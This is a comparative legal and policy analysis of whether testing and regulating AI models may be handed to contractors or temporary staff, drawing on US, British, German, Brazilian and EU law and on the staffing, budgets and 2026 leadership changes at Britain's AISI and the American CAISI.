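*Slaughter* did not decide whether the President may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers or ordinary civil servants. The administration has weakened civil servants' protection in another way, by creating an employment category called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March. Under the rule, people in career posts that influence policy become at-will employees. There are an estimated 50,000 such posts, about 2% of the federal workforce.

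Reclassified federal employees cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears such cases, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). They can't challenge the reclassification either, though they may still sue over discrimination or retaliation. The President chooses which posts to reclassify. Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* that he reclassified close to 8,000 in June 2026. Agencies had a week to carry out the change, according to Wagner (2026) in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*.

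The administration argues that supervisors find it very hard to remove employees who perform badly, misbehave or deliberately undermine presidential directives (quoted in Luhby, 2026, *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*). Democracy Forward, a legal group representing unions and other opponents, replies that the rule invites politically motivated firings. About 94% of more than 40,000 public comments opposed the proposal, though commenters aren't a representative sample.

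The rule also changes who investigates complaints of retaliation against whistleblowers. An independent office used to do this, but for reclassified employees the agency itself now does. The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a commentary hostile to the rule, points out that the official deciding a complaint may be a political appointee. An AI tester who lost their job after accusing managers of hiding a dangerous result could therefore have to complain to the agency that had employed them.

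Presidents have less freedom to fire people if they ignore the civil service statute altogether. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled that firings based directly on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution had violated both the statute and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Higher courts may disagree, and the ruling does not directly restore protection to people in the new schedule.

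At CAISI, the schedule could most easily cover career staff who write testing guidelines, negotiate access with developers or advise the Commerce Secretary on results. Including an engineer would be harder to justify if the job involved only running tests, but it might also involve helping to choose which risks to test, which looks more like policy. The change would matter little to fixed-term staff, whose jobs end anyway. The centre's director lost the post before the President reclassified anyone.

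### Britain's rules on appointment and contracting out

British law concentrates on how people enter the civil service. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must normally select civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, which means advertising the post, assessing candidates without bias and appointing the best person available. The independent Civil Service Commission oversees recruitment and allows exceptions, some of which AISI uses. Once appointed, civil servants rely mainly on ordinary employment law for protection against unfair dismissal.

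These rules make it harder for ministers to give jobs to friends, but they don't cover a consultancy that a department hires through procurement. Ministers take few decisions in person, and in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may act in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Contractors generally need permission from a statute to use a minister's legal powers.

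The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 gives British ministers a general way to authorise contractors to perform government functions. A minister can make an order, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, opening a function to contractors if an official could have performed it. The minister may then authorise a particular contractor for up to ten years, but can revoke the authorisation at any time and can still perform the function directly. The contractor's acts generally count in law as the minister's own, so the government remains responsible for them.

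Section 71 of the Act keeps four kinds of function from contractors:

- the judicial power of a court or tribunal
- functions that necessarily affect a person's liberty
- powers to enter, search or seize property
- making subordinate legislation, such as regulations

The rules on liberty and property have narrow exceptions, such as one for the official receivers who deal with insolvencies. Parliament can also give any of these powers to outsiders through a separate statute.

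Because AISI's tests are voluntary, it can hire a firm to help without using the 1994 Act. If Parliament gave AISI's minister the power to demand documents from AI developers, search their offices and fine them, a contractor could not carry out the searches under the Act. An order might still let a contractor issue the demands and the fines, because a written demand for documents isn't a search and a fine on a company doesn't affect anyone's liberty. American policy would be stricter about the fines, because deciding to impose one means using government authority against a private party.

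### Do agencies follow the rules?

Critics object that nobody enforces these limits. The American policy letter gives them some support, since its final sections bar people from using it as grounds to sue the government. The office that issued the letter also acknowledged concerns that the line between public and private work had blurred, and that contractors might already be doing work reserved for government employees.

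The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied service contracts at the Department of Homeland Security in 2007. More than half of the 117 work descriptions it examined covered services that closely supported inherently governmental functions. In the nine cases GAO studied in detail, officials had not assessed the risk of contractors influencing government decisions.

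A 2012 GAO report on the armed forces described a more serious problem. The Army and Air Force had identified about 2,000 instances of contractors performing inherently governmental functions. GAO followed up 12 cases and found contractors still doing the work in eight. Both reports are old and neither concerns AI, and 12 cases can't show how common the problem was. But these cases show that an agency may recognise a breach and let it continue, perhaps because it has nobody else to do the work.

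The constitutional limits are easier to enforce because regulated parties have a reason to go to court. Lucia got a new hearing, and the horseracing litigation led Congress to rewrite a statute. An AI developer facing a large fine would have the money and motive to bring a similar case. Nobody has the same incentive to sue when a contractor quietly shapes an agency's advice and no penalty follows.

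Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2013 that G4S and Serco, two firms that electronically tagged offenders for the Ministry of Justice, had charged the ministry for months or years after monitoring had stopped. The problem was weak supervision of a contract. It involved no breach of the 1994 Act, and the Act's list of reserved powers would not have prevented it. The ministry could have found the overcharging by comparing invoices with records of who was wearing a tag. An official who receives a contractor's report on a frontier model has no such simple check, and may need to repeat some of the tests.

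## Is testing an AI model an exercise of sovereign authority?

No court appears to have decided whether testing an AI model is an exercise of sovereign authority. Courts have considered similar work, including speed checks, vehicle inspections and the certification of building firms, and they have ruled on who may staff a regulatory agency. They often let outsiders take measurements, but tend to be stricter if a measurement leads directly to a fine or a ban, or if the person taking it can force others to cooperate.

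### Speed checks and vehicle inspections in Germany

In August 2018 a driver in Hesse passed a speed check at 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and the regional authority fined the driver €10. The operator of the speed gun worked for a private company, which leased him to the municipality for about €23 an hour. The head of the district had appointed him an auxiliary police officer, and the measurement record gave the impression that he was a municipal employee. The local court acquitted the driver, and the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld the acquittal in November 2019. Verkehrsjurist (2019), a legal journal of the motoring club ACE, printed the ruling.

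The Frankfurt court held that monitoring moving traffic is a core task of the state, because it protects life and health and follows from the state's monopoly on force. Only people in a relationship of loyalty to the state may do it. To delegate a sovereign power, an authority needs a statute specifying what is delegated, why and how, and how the state will control the result. The court added that some core powers can't be delegated at all. No statute allowed private speed checks, and the law on leasing workers didn't authorize them either, because a leased worker remains the firm's employee even while taking instructions from someone else. The authority therefore could not use the evidence, and the driver did not have to show that the reading was wrong.

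The court also accepted a finding that the mayor had deliberately disguised the arrangement. Judges might be more lenient towards an authority that made an honest mistake, but this court treated the lack of a legal basis as sufficient to exclude the evidence.

In January 2020 the same court extended its reasoning to parking. It acknowledged that parking offences threaten life and health less directly and that wardens don't need measuring devices, but it still required a statute. According to the Hessian interior minister's answer to Rahn's parliamentary question, *Überwachung von Parkverstößen durch private Dienstleister* (2020), his ministry told the regional authorities to stop using leased workers at once, revoke their appointments and drop any open case that relied on their observations. A survey that month had counted 210 such jobs in Hessian towns, although some people held more than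 one.

The Frankfurt court said in 2017 that authorities may still use technical help from private firms as long as they stay in charge of the procedure. Under a decree in Polizei Hessen's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch örtliche Ordnungsbehörden und Polizeibehörden* (2025), a firm may supply the device, but its pay may not depend on the results. Trained auxiliary officers must operate the device, and the authority's own staff must evaluate the files and decide whether to pursue a case. The firm may not sort the data beforehand, even to remove pictures it considers useless as evidence.

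The staff who do this work don't need protected tenure. The court observed that the municipality could have solved its problem by hiring an employee, and had since done so. Despite its language about loyalty, the court therefore distinguished between the authority's employees and those of other employers, not between career officials and everyone else.

Bavaria's highest court is more permissive, and confirmed its position eight days before the Frankfurt ruling. According to the minister's answer to Rahn, it treats leased workers as municipal staff if they work on the municipality's premises, within its organisation and under its instructions. Bavaria's official rules, in Gesetze Bayern's *Zusätzliche Bestimmungen für die kommunale Überwachung der zulässigen Höchstgeschwindigkeit von Fahrzeugen*, also let a municipality have a private firm provide the operators and evaluate the film, subject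 to conditions. Two German states therefore apply different rules to the same job under the same Article 33(4).

Vehicle inspection in Germany relies heavily on private organisations such as TÜV and DEKRA. Federal law sets the qualifications inspectors need and the defects they must look for, and the states recognise and supervise the organisations. An inspector decides whether a car receives the sticker it needs. If the car is too dangerous to drive, the inspector removes the old sticker and notifies the registration authority, which can ban the car from the road. Like the clinic companies in Hesse, the inspectors are entrusted private bodies.

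In 1967 the Federal Court of Justice held that an officially recognised vehicle expert exercises public authority, so the state must pay for damage caused by a careless inspection. The court reasoned that the expert's examination is so closely connected with the authority's decision that it forms part of that decision. An inspector arguably has more power over a car owner than the speed-gun operator had over the driver, since the operator couldn't impose the fine. But the inspector's role, unlike the operator's, has a basis in statute.

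### Agency staff in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court began with a strict rule and later relaxed it. A law of July 2000 placed the staff of federal regulatory agencies under ordinary labour law, to give the agencies more freedom in managing staff. Two political parties directly challenged the law's constitutionality in cases ADI 2310 and ADI 2315. They argued that inspection is an inherent function of the state and requires prerogatives that an employment contract doesn't provide (Jordão, Cabral Junior and Brumati, 2020, *O STF e o controle das leis sobre o regime jurídico*).

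In December 2000, Justice Marco Aurélio issued an interim order in ADI 2310 suspending the main staffing provisions. He reasoned that people who inspect and police companies need the guarantees of public office to act without fear. His argument was about tenure, while the Frankfurt court's was about who employed the operator.

The full court never ruled on the merits, because the government changed the law first. *Lei nº 10.871, de 20 de maio de 2004* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2004) created permanent careers in the agencies, including one for specialists in telecommunications regulation. It also let agencies hire temporary staff, and another party promptly challenged that provision, according to Jordão and colleagues.

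A separate line of cases concerns Brazil's professional councils, which license and discipline doctors, engineers and other professionals. A 1998 law was meant to turn the councils into private bodies. In 2002 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down most of it, holding that the state cannot delegate to a private entity the powers to police, tax and punish. The ruling did not settle how a council should employ its staff.

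In the petition *Ação direta de inconstitucionalidade* (Procuradoria-Geral da República, 2015), the federal prosecutor general argued that the councils' staff should hold public-law posts. He wrote that the councils investigate misconduct and impose penalties, using discretion and coercion to restrict individual rights. He also argued that they are part of the federal administration and should follow its employment rules.

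Supreme Court Justice Moraes disagreed in his opinion, *Voto-Vista* (2020). He thought the legislature could let the councils use labour contracts because they choose their own leaders and are funded by members' fees, not the federal budget. Under the public-law regime, a statute would have to create every post and fix its pay, which would make the councils less independent. The court adopted this position in September 2020. Marco Aurélio had seen public office as protecting individual inspectors, while Moraes saw its rules as a threat to the institution's autonomy. Both could be right, since a tenured inspector may work for an agency that can't get its posts approved.

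Another justice, Fachin (2020), questioned the 2002 ruling itself in his opinion in the case, *Voto-Vogal*. In his view, private entities may carry out important public functions if doing so fulfils the constitution's aims, and a council's policing powers do not determine its legal form.

In October 2020 the court went further in a case about BHTrans, a traffic management company controlled by the city of Belo Horizonte. A lower court had allowed BHTrans to monitor drivers but not to fine them. The Supreme Court allowed both, provided that a statute delegates the power, the state owns most of the company, and the company provides only a public service that belongs to the state and faces no competitors in doing so. It reasoned that if the constitution lets the state create such a company, the state may also give it the means to do its job. The state still could not delegate the power to make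 the rules.

The court removed a more general obstacle to contract staff in November 2024, in ADI 2135. A 1998 constitutional amendment had ended the requirement that each level of government employ its staff under a single legal regime. According to FENASPS (2024), a federation of public-sector unions, the challenge dated from January 2000, and the court suspended the change in August 2007 because it had received 298 votes in the lower house, short of the 308 it needed. The final ruling upheld the amendment for the future and left existing officials under their old regime. Legislatures can therefore choose labour contracts for more public jobs, though the ruling did not list the functions that still need tenure.

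Brazilian law now gives more weight to whether the institution is public and has a statutory power than to whether each employee has tenure. These rulings don't help a private, profit-making AI auditor that wants to impose penalties, because the 2002 decision is still an obstacle.

### Certifiers under EU law

The EU's Court of Justice treats much technical certification as ordinary business. *Rina* (2015) concerned companies that certify building firms as fit to bid for public works in Italy. Italy required the certifiers to have their registered office there, arguing that they exercised official authority. The court rejected this argument because national rules determined the content of the assessments, the state supervised the certifiers, and they lacked the independent decision-making power of a public authority. It reached this conclusion even though a building firm could not bid for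 many contracts without a certificate.

In 2009 the court had reached a similar conclusion about private vehicle inspectors in Portugal. It accepted that inspectors draw a legal conclusion from a technical test when they grant or refuse a certificate. But they applied fixed criteria under state supervision and could not make an owner comply; the police and the courts handled enforcement.

German judges saw public authority in almost the same work because they were deciding who pays when an inspector is careless, while the EU court was deciding whether a state could exclude providers from other member states or restrict their business. Like the EU rulings on nationality, *Rina* leaves a government free to choose what kind of staff it uses.

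### What the courts look at

A finding has **binding effect** if it changes someone's legal position without a further decision, as when an inspector refuses to issue a sticker. A speed reading isn't binding, because an authority still has to impose the fine. The Frankfurt court nevertheless treated taking the measurement as an exercise of sovereign authority. It pointed out that Germany has about seven million fine proceedings a year and that most of them rest on evidence from technical devices. In such cases, the authority may have little to add.

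The certifiers in *Rina* had almost no discretion, and that was decisive. AI testers have much more, since they choose the questions, decide how many attempts a model gets and what tools it may use, and grade answers that experts could mark differently. The *Rina* reasoning therefore applies less readily to an AI evaluator working without a detailed standard than to a vehicle inspector with a list of defects. This could change if governments adopted fixed protocols.

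**Coercion** is the easiest feature to identify. The AI Security Institute's voluntary tests involve none. But when a company can be fined for refusing a demand for access, the people who enforce that demand are using public power.

The courts also ask how much control the state keeps over the result. In Frankfurt, private help was acceptable if the authority ran the procedure. State supervision counted in *Rina*, and majority public ownership helped BHTrans in Brazil. These forms of control don't all protect against the same mistakes. For example, a government that fully owns a testing company may still be unable to tell whether the company's tests are any good.

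### The biology case, task by task

Suppose that a national authority in Germany, Brazil or the United States had the Commission's powers in the biology case. The classification below is by analogy, since no court has ruled on these tasks for AI. For Germany, "officials" means career officials as a rule, with the exceptions that Article 33(4) allows.

| Task | Germany | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
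| Design a test | Outsiders may do it; the authority adopts the test | Outsiders may do it; the agency adopts the test | Contractors may do it; federal employees decide if it becomes a rule |
| Obtain access | By agreement, outsiders may help; by order, officials or a body empowered by statute | By agreement, outsiders may help; by order, a public body | By agreement, contractors may help; by order, federal employees |
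| Collect evidence | Outsiders may help; Hesse would probably require the authority's own staff if the result directly proves an offence | Outsiders may probably help a public body | Contractors may do it |
| Judge the evidence | Outsiders may advise; the authority must reach its own conclusion | Outsiders may advise; a public body must reach the conclusion | Contractors may recommend; federal employees must be able to assess the advice |
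| Decide what the law requires | Officials | A public body | Federal employees |
| Order a change or impose a penalty | Officials | A public body, or perhaps a state-controlled company empowered by statute | Federal employees |
| Defend the decision in court | The authority, which may hire outside lawyers | Normally public attorneys | Government lawyers, unless a statute allows outside ones |

The three countries agree most clearly about orders and fines. An order to withdraw a model binds the developer, may require a difficult judgement about risk, and has the state's power behind it. No private laboratory in any of the three could issue one on its own authority. The countries still differ on whether the person who signs the order needs tenure.

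Test design looks harmless by comparison, and outsiders can do nearly all of it except set the pass mark. If a regulation bars the release of models that score above a certain level, whoever sets that level is making a rule, and all three systems reserve that step to public authorities.

Compelled access divides them more sharply because it combines a legal demand with technical work. In the biology case, an official orders the developer to open its systems, and an engineer then logs in, removes safeguards and runs the questions. American policy lets an agency separate these steps. A federal employee would make the demand, and a supervised contractor could provide the inspection services.

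German courts might not accept the separation. Under the Frankfurt reasoning, an engineer employed by a private firm would be taking part in a sovereign measure, so a statute would have to authorise the work. Under the Bavarian reasoning, the same engineer might count as the authority's own staff if they worked within its organisation and under its instructions. In Brazil, a public agency would have to make the demand, but it is unclear how far a private firm could then act inside the developer's systems. The 2002 ruling forbids delegating police power to a private body but does not settle where technical assistance ends.

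A legislature can remove much of this doubt by writing the outsider's role into the law, as Article 92 of the AI Act does for the Commission's independent experts. German law doesn't govern the Commission's staffing, but a German statute with a similar provision, a clear purpose and rules on supervision would meet the main objection in the speed-gun case.

The countries might also disagree about a test score that triggers a legal duty. Suppose a law required government approval for any model that scored above 60% on a specified biology test. A private laboratory runs the test, the model scores 63%, and the developer must wait for approval. Under the German reasoning of 1967, the laboratory's work would probably be part of the public decision. The state could still use the laboratory, but would need to entrust the task to it by statute and supervise its work, as the state does with vehicle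 inspectors.

American rules would probably allow a contractor to run the test. If officials chose the test and the threshold, the contractor would have little freedom in applying them, though an official might still have to confirm that the duty applied. *Rina* also treats fixed criteria as a reason to find no official authority. Brazil's answer is harder to predict because a court could treat the score as either a technical fact or the first step in policing the developer.

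A fixed threshold reduces the tester's discretion, which makes the work look more technical, but it also makes the result more binding. Courts consider both features, so a government can't make a private test legally safe just by making it mechanical.

The AI Act already attaches legal consequences to a number that private companies calculate. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission when a model meets that condition. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission decides. A law based on biology scores could work the same way, with the score creating a presumption that an official can set aside.

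### When advice decides the case

All these classifications assume that an official can receive technical advice and then decide. In the biology case, the question set suggests a danger and the laboratory trial does not. Outside virologists advise the authority that the trial was too small to be reassuring and that a newer model would probably help beginners more. The official in charge, a lawyer who can't assess either claim, signs an order restricting the model. Legally the virologists only gave advice, but they may in effect have made the decision.

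The problem is worse for AI than for speed checks because a low score has at least two explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. The finding "no dangerous help observed" looks the same in both cases. The official would have to know which methods the testers didn't try, and a short report is least likely to include those.

Requiring a career official to sign the order doesn't solve this. Tenure may help her resist a minister who wants the order dropped, but it doesn't give her the knowledge of virology she needs to judge the expert's findings. The United States addresses this by keeping employees who can evaluate a contractor's work. The German ruling of 1967 instead makes the state responsible for the expert's mistakes, which helps people harmed by a bad inspection but comes too late to correct the decision.

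Defenders of outside advice can reply that officials and judges often rely on knowledge they don't have. A judge who hears a surgeon's evidence in a negligence case doesn't need to know how to perform surgery. She can ask for reasons, hear the other side and appoint a second expert, and an authority that tests AI models can do the same.

Written reasons let a non-specialist find some errors. The authority could require the virologists to state which version of the model they used, how many attempts it had, what they excluded, and what result would have changed their minds. An official can then see whether the conclusion follows from the results, even if she can't judge the results. The Hessian decree also suggests that the authority should receive all the raw data, including failed runs, and that the laboratory's fee should not depend on what it finds.

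Review by the developer is useful but one-sided. The developer knows the model best and has a strong reason to expose a test that exaggerates the danger, but much less reason to point out a danger the test missed. An authority that relies on the developer's objections will therefore correct false alarms more reliably than missed dangers, unless it asks a separate group to look for what the tests missed.

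If a second team tests the model by a different method and reaches the same result, the official has a better reason to accept it. If the teams disagree, she knows that there is a real choice to make, and she can ask each team to explain the difference. Tests of AI models are also easier to repeat than speed measurements. In the speed-gun case, the local court refused to reconstruct the evidence from a mobile device afterwards, and nobody could repeat the original measurement. An authority can repeat a question set on an AI model within days if the developer keeps the same version available.

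The laboratory trial, however, takes weeks to repeat. The field is also small, so two teams may have trained together or used the same methods, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. And someone has to choose the second team and understand why its results differ. An authority with no technical employees would need another adviser for that, and would have the same problem checking that adviser's work.

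In an urgent case, the authority may have no time for any of this before its first decision. It could still issue a temporary order with a set expiry date and have a second team run the question set while the model is off the market.

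## How do Britain and the United States hire their AI testers?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both employ people who can run and check tests of AI models, and both may skip parts of normal civil service recruitment to hire them. Neither can give orders or impose fines, so their experience mainly concerns technical tasks, from designing a test to judging the evidence.

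### Class approvals at AISI

In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission that it would struggle to hire AI specialists through the usual open competitions. Such specialists are used to starting work about a week after they apply, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018*, a department can appoint someone for up to two years without a full competition if the need is urgent or the job is short-term. But the Commission must approve the appointment in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director. Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* puts that minimum at £97,000. AISI's senior specialists earn more, so AISI would have needed separate permission to appoint each of them this way.

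A class approval replaces these requests with a single decision about a type of job:

1. The department makes a business case. AISI's case was that it had to start work quickly and that the rest of government lacked the skills.
2. The Commission sets conditions on the kind of role and on how AISI selects people, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. AISI appoints people who meet the conditions without asking the Commission again.
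4. AISI reports the appointments to the Commission, which monitors whether they meet the conditions and publishes a list every six months.

The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first, then more as AISI's reporting improved. It has since given class approvals to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointees between April and October 2025, all on 24-month terms. They include the head of testing, the chief information security officer and the head of alignment, who leads research on making AI systems do what people intend. AISI therefore gives temporary appointments to people who run its main programmes, as well as to extra engineers. By contrast, the competition regulator, also on the list, used its approval to borrow lawyers from law firms for five to eight months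 at a time.

Most of the 15 AISI appointments will probably end in 2027. The Commission must approve any extension beyond two years, and only staff in the most junior grades can move from a temporary to a permanent appointment without a new open competition. A head of testing who wanted to stay would have to get an extension or win the job against outside candidates.

The interviews can show that a candidate is competent, but not whether a better one would have applied if AISI had advertised the job. People who never heard about the job can do little to challenge the hire, because the Commission accepts complaints only about competitions. Publishing the names at least lets outsiders see whom AISI has hired. The Commission and AISI both describe the scheme as a success, but the Commission's account gives no figures on how fast AISI now hires or how long people stay.

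Across the civil service, departments appointed 4,498 of 60,544 people by exception in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report. A 2024 review of the exceptions that departments approve themselves, which don't include class approvals, recommended clearer justifications and better tracking. The Commission checked a year later and found that only about half the organisations had fully adopted the recommendations, according to its publication *Exceptions*.

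### Pay and vetting at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also advertises jobs publicly. Its August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, sets out five pay levels, each combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
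| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half the total. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at level 7. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the person who would lead the institute jointly with its chief research officer. A top specialist can therefore earn more than a new director. The government expects the director to stay at least three years, but the contract doesn't require it.

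Candidates for the August job had to send a CV and cover note, complete a work test at home and pass four interviews. They also needed security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. AISI may hire people of any nationality, but the clearance rules can keep a foreign expert out of classified discussions. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes this problem and adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

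People appointed by exception are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to be honest, objective and impartial. According to Owen, the department that employs them is responsible for background checks and for handling any concerns about propriety. The August advertisement requires a criminal record check but doesn't mention shareholdings or other financial interests, though AISI may ask about them later in the process.

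A dispute at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, shows how much can depend on the government's judgement. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about this in September 2026. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called it a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it.

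AISI supplements its own employees with secondees and consultants. It has also awarded over £27 million in research grants to more than 60 outside teams through its Alignment Project. These teams add to the available methods, but AISI still makes its own judgements about particular models.

### Direct hiring at the American centre

The American centre can hire under direct-hire authority, which applies to jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. In a job notice for its Frontier Assessment team, the centre, then called CAISI, asked candidates for a résumé of no more than two pages. According to the notice, everyone who meets the minimum qualifications is referred to the official who makes the choice, and the centre doesn't have to score and rank them or give preference to military veterans. Applicants qualify through experience, not degrees, and the senior grade requires at least a year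 of advanced technical work, such as designing AI research methods and leading technical projects.

Britain and the United States relax different parts of the normal hiring procedure. A class approval lets Britain's AISI hire people without advertising the job. American direct hiring still uses a public notice but drops the formal ranking of candidates, which gives the manager more freedom to choose. American appointments can also last longer, since the centre may extend them for up to four years without another competition.

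The notice gives these employees little job security. The centre may require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them serves the public interest. That decision can depend on the agency's needs and the government's goals as well as the employee's performance and conduct. A manager who disliked a tester's findings would not have to make a case for dismissal during that year, because the job would end if nobody signed the certification.

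The American notice is more specific about conflicts of interest than AISI's advertisement. New employees must file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting and another every year. Officials can use these reports to check, for example, whether a tester owns shares in a company whose model the tester would assess.

The White House sees many of these jobs as temporary. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to other work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thought this would take more money. American agencies can also lend each other employees, who keep their permanent posts while they are away. A small testing body can therefore borrow a chemist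 or a security specialist without competing with AI companies to hire one.

Private partners do some of the test design. In February 2025 the centre announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and private customers. The two do the research jointly, whereas in an ordinary contract the agency buys a finished service. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, which appeared in October 2026. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

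The government chose chemistry as the test's subject, and Scale's head of policy said that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work fits the American rules on contractors. But Scale chose many of the details that determine what the test can detect, and the government will need its own chemists to notice a poor choice. The partnership also took 20 months to produce its first test, so hiring a private firm did not guarantee speed.

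### Budgets and headcount

The available figures for the size of AISI's staff differ. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a March 2026 advertisement that uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, gives a figure of around 250. The June advertisement for a director gives approximately 200, including over 100 technical staff. People may have left in between, or one figure may include secondees and contractors that the other leaves out.

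The only estimate of the American centre's staff is indirect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, says AISI has more than three times as many staff. That would put the American figure below about 67 if AISI has 200 people, or below about 83 if it has 250.

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. ABC News reports that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years and brings the American total to about $15 million. Both ratios put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

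That is consistent with Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The article also says that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, which must cover several years if both figures are right. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, but doesn't specify the period it covers.

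The American budget leaves little room for hiring. If the centre spent $200,000 a year on each employee, including benefits, $10 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratory work.

### The American centre in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave innovation more weight than safety, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. ABC News reports that the centre has also lost staff, but doesn't say how many or when.

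In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then within days replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns on his fourth day, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from sources, who said the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The accounts could both be true if Burns started work before that process was finished.

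In May the centre signed its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department later took the section about the three new agreements off its website without explaining why.

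On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Section 3 tells a small group of national security bodies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that no outside experts can catch a mistake.

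The order appears to give the centre a supporting role. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says the centre takes part in the administration's system for testing models before release, and Transformer reported in the summer that officials expected it to be "crucial" to the voluntary standards. Neither report lists the centre's tasks. The administration finished the framework for the reviews by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not say whether they would publish it. The centre may do much of the technical work while the NSA makes the main decision on cyber risks. The classified part of that work will require security clearance, which reduces the number of people the government can hire for it.

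A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the administration implemented the order. At the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter asking two White House officials to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre had still not resumed publication in November.

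The centre also had little influence on the government's most prominent decision about a model, the Commerce Department's use of export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reports that the test results made little difference and that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

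Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting director. He had become head of NIST, the centre's parent body, three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

By October the centre had its present name, CAISSI, and the White House was planning to move three of its senior officials closer to the president's staff. CNA, citing a report in The Information, says they would answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a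 White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

### Can governments recruit these people?

Governments can't match the pay at AI companies, and many people believe they can't compete for staff. Kratsios told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. AISI's top specialist salary of £145,000 is far below what a leading company offers an experienced researcher, particularly once shares are included.

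Yet both governments have hired people from those companies. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The American centre employs Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Burns, a specialist from two leading AI companies, was also willing to take the director's job, but the government decided not to keep him.

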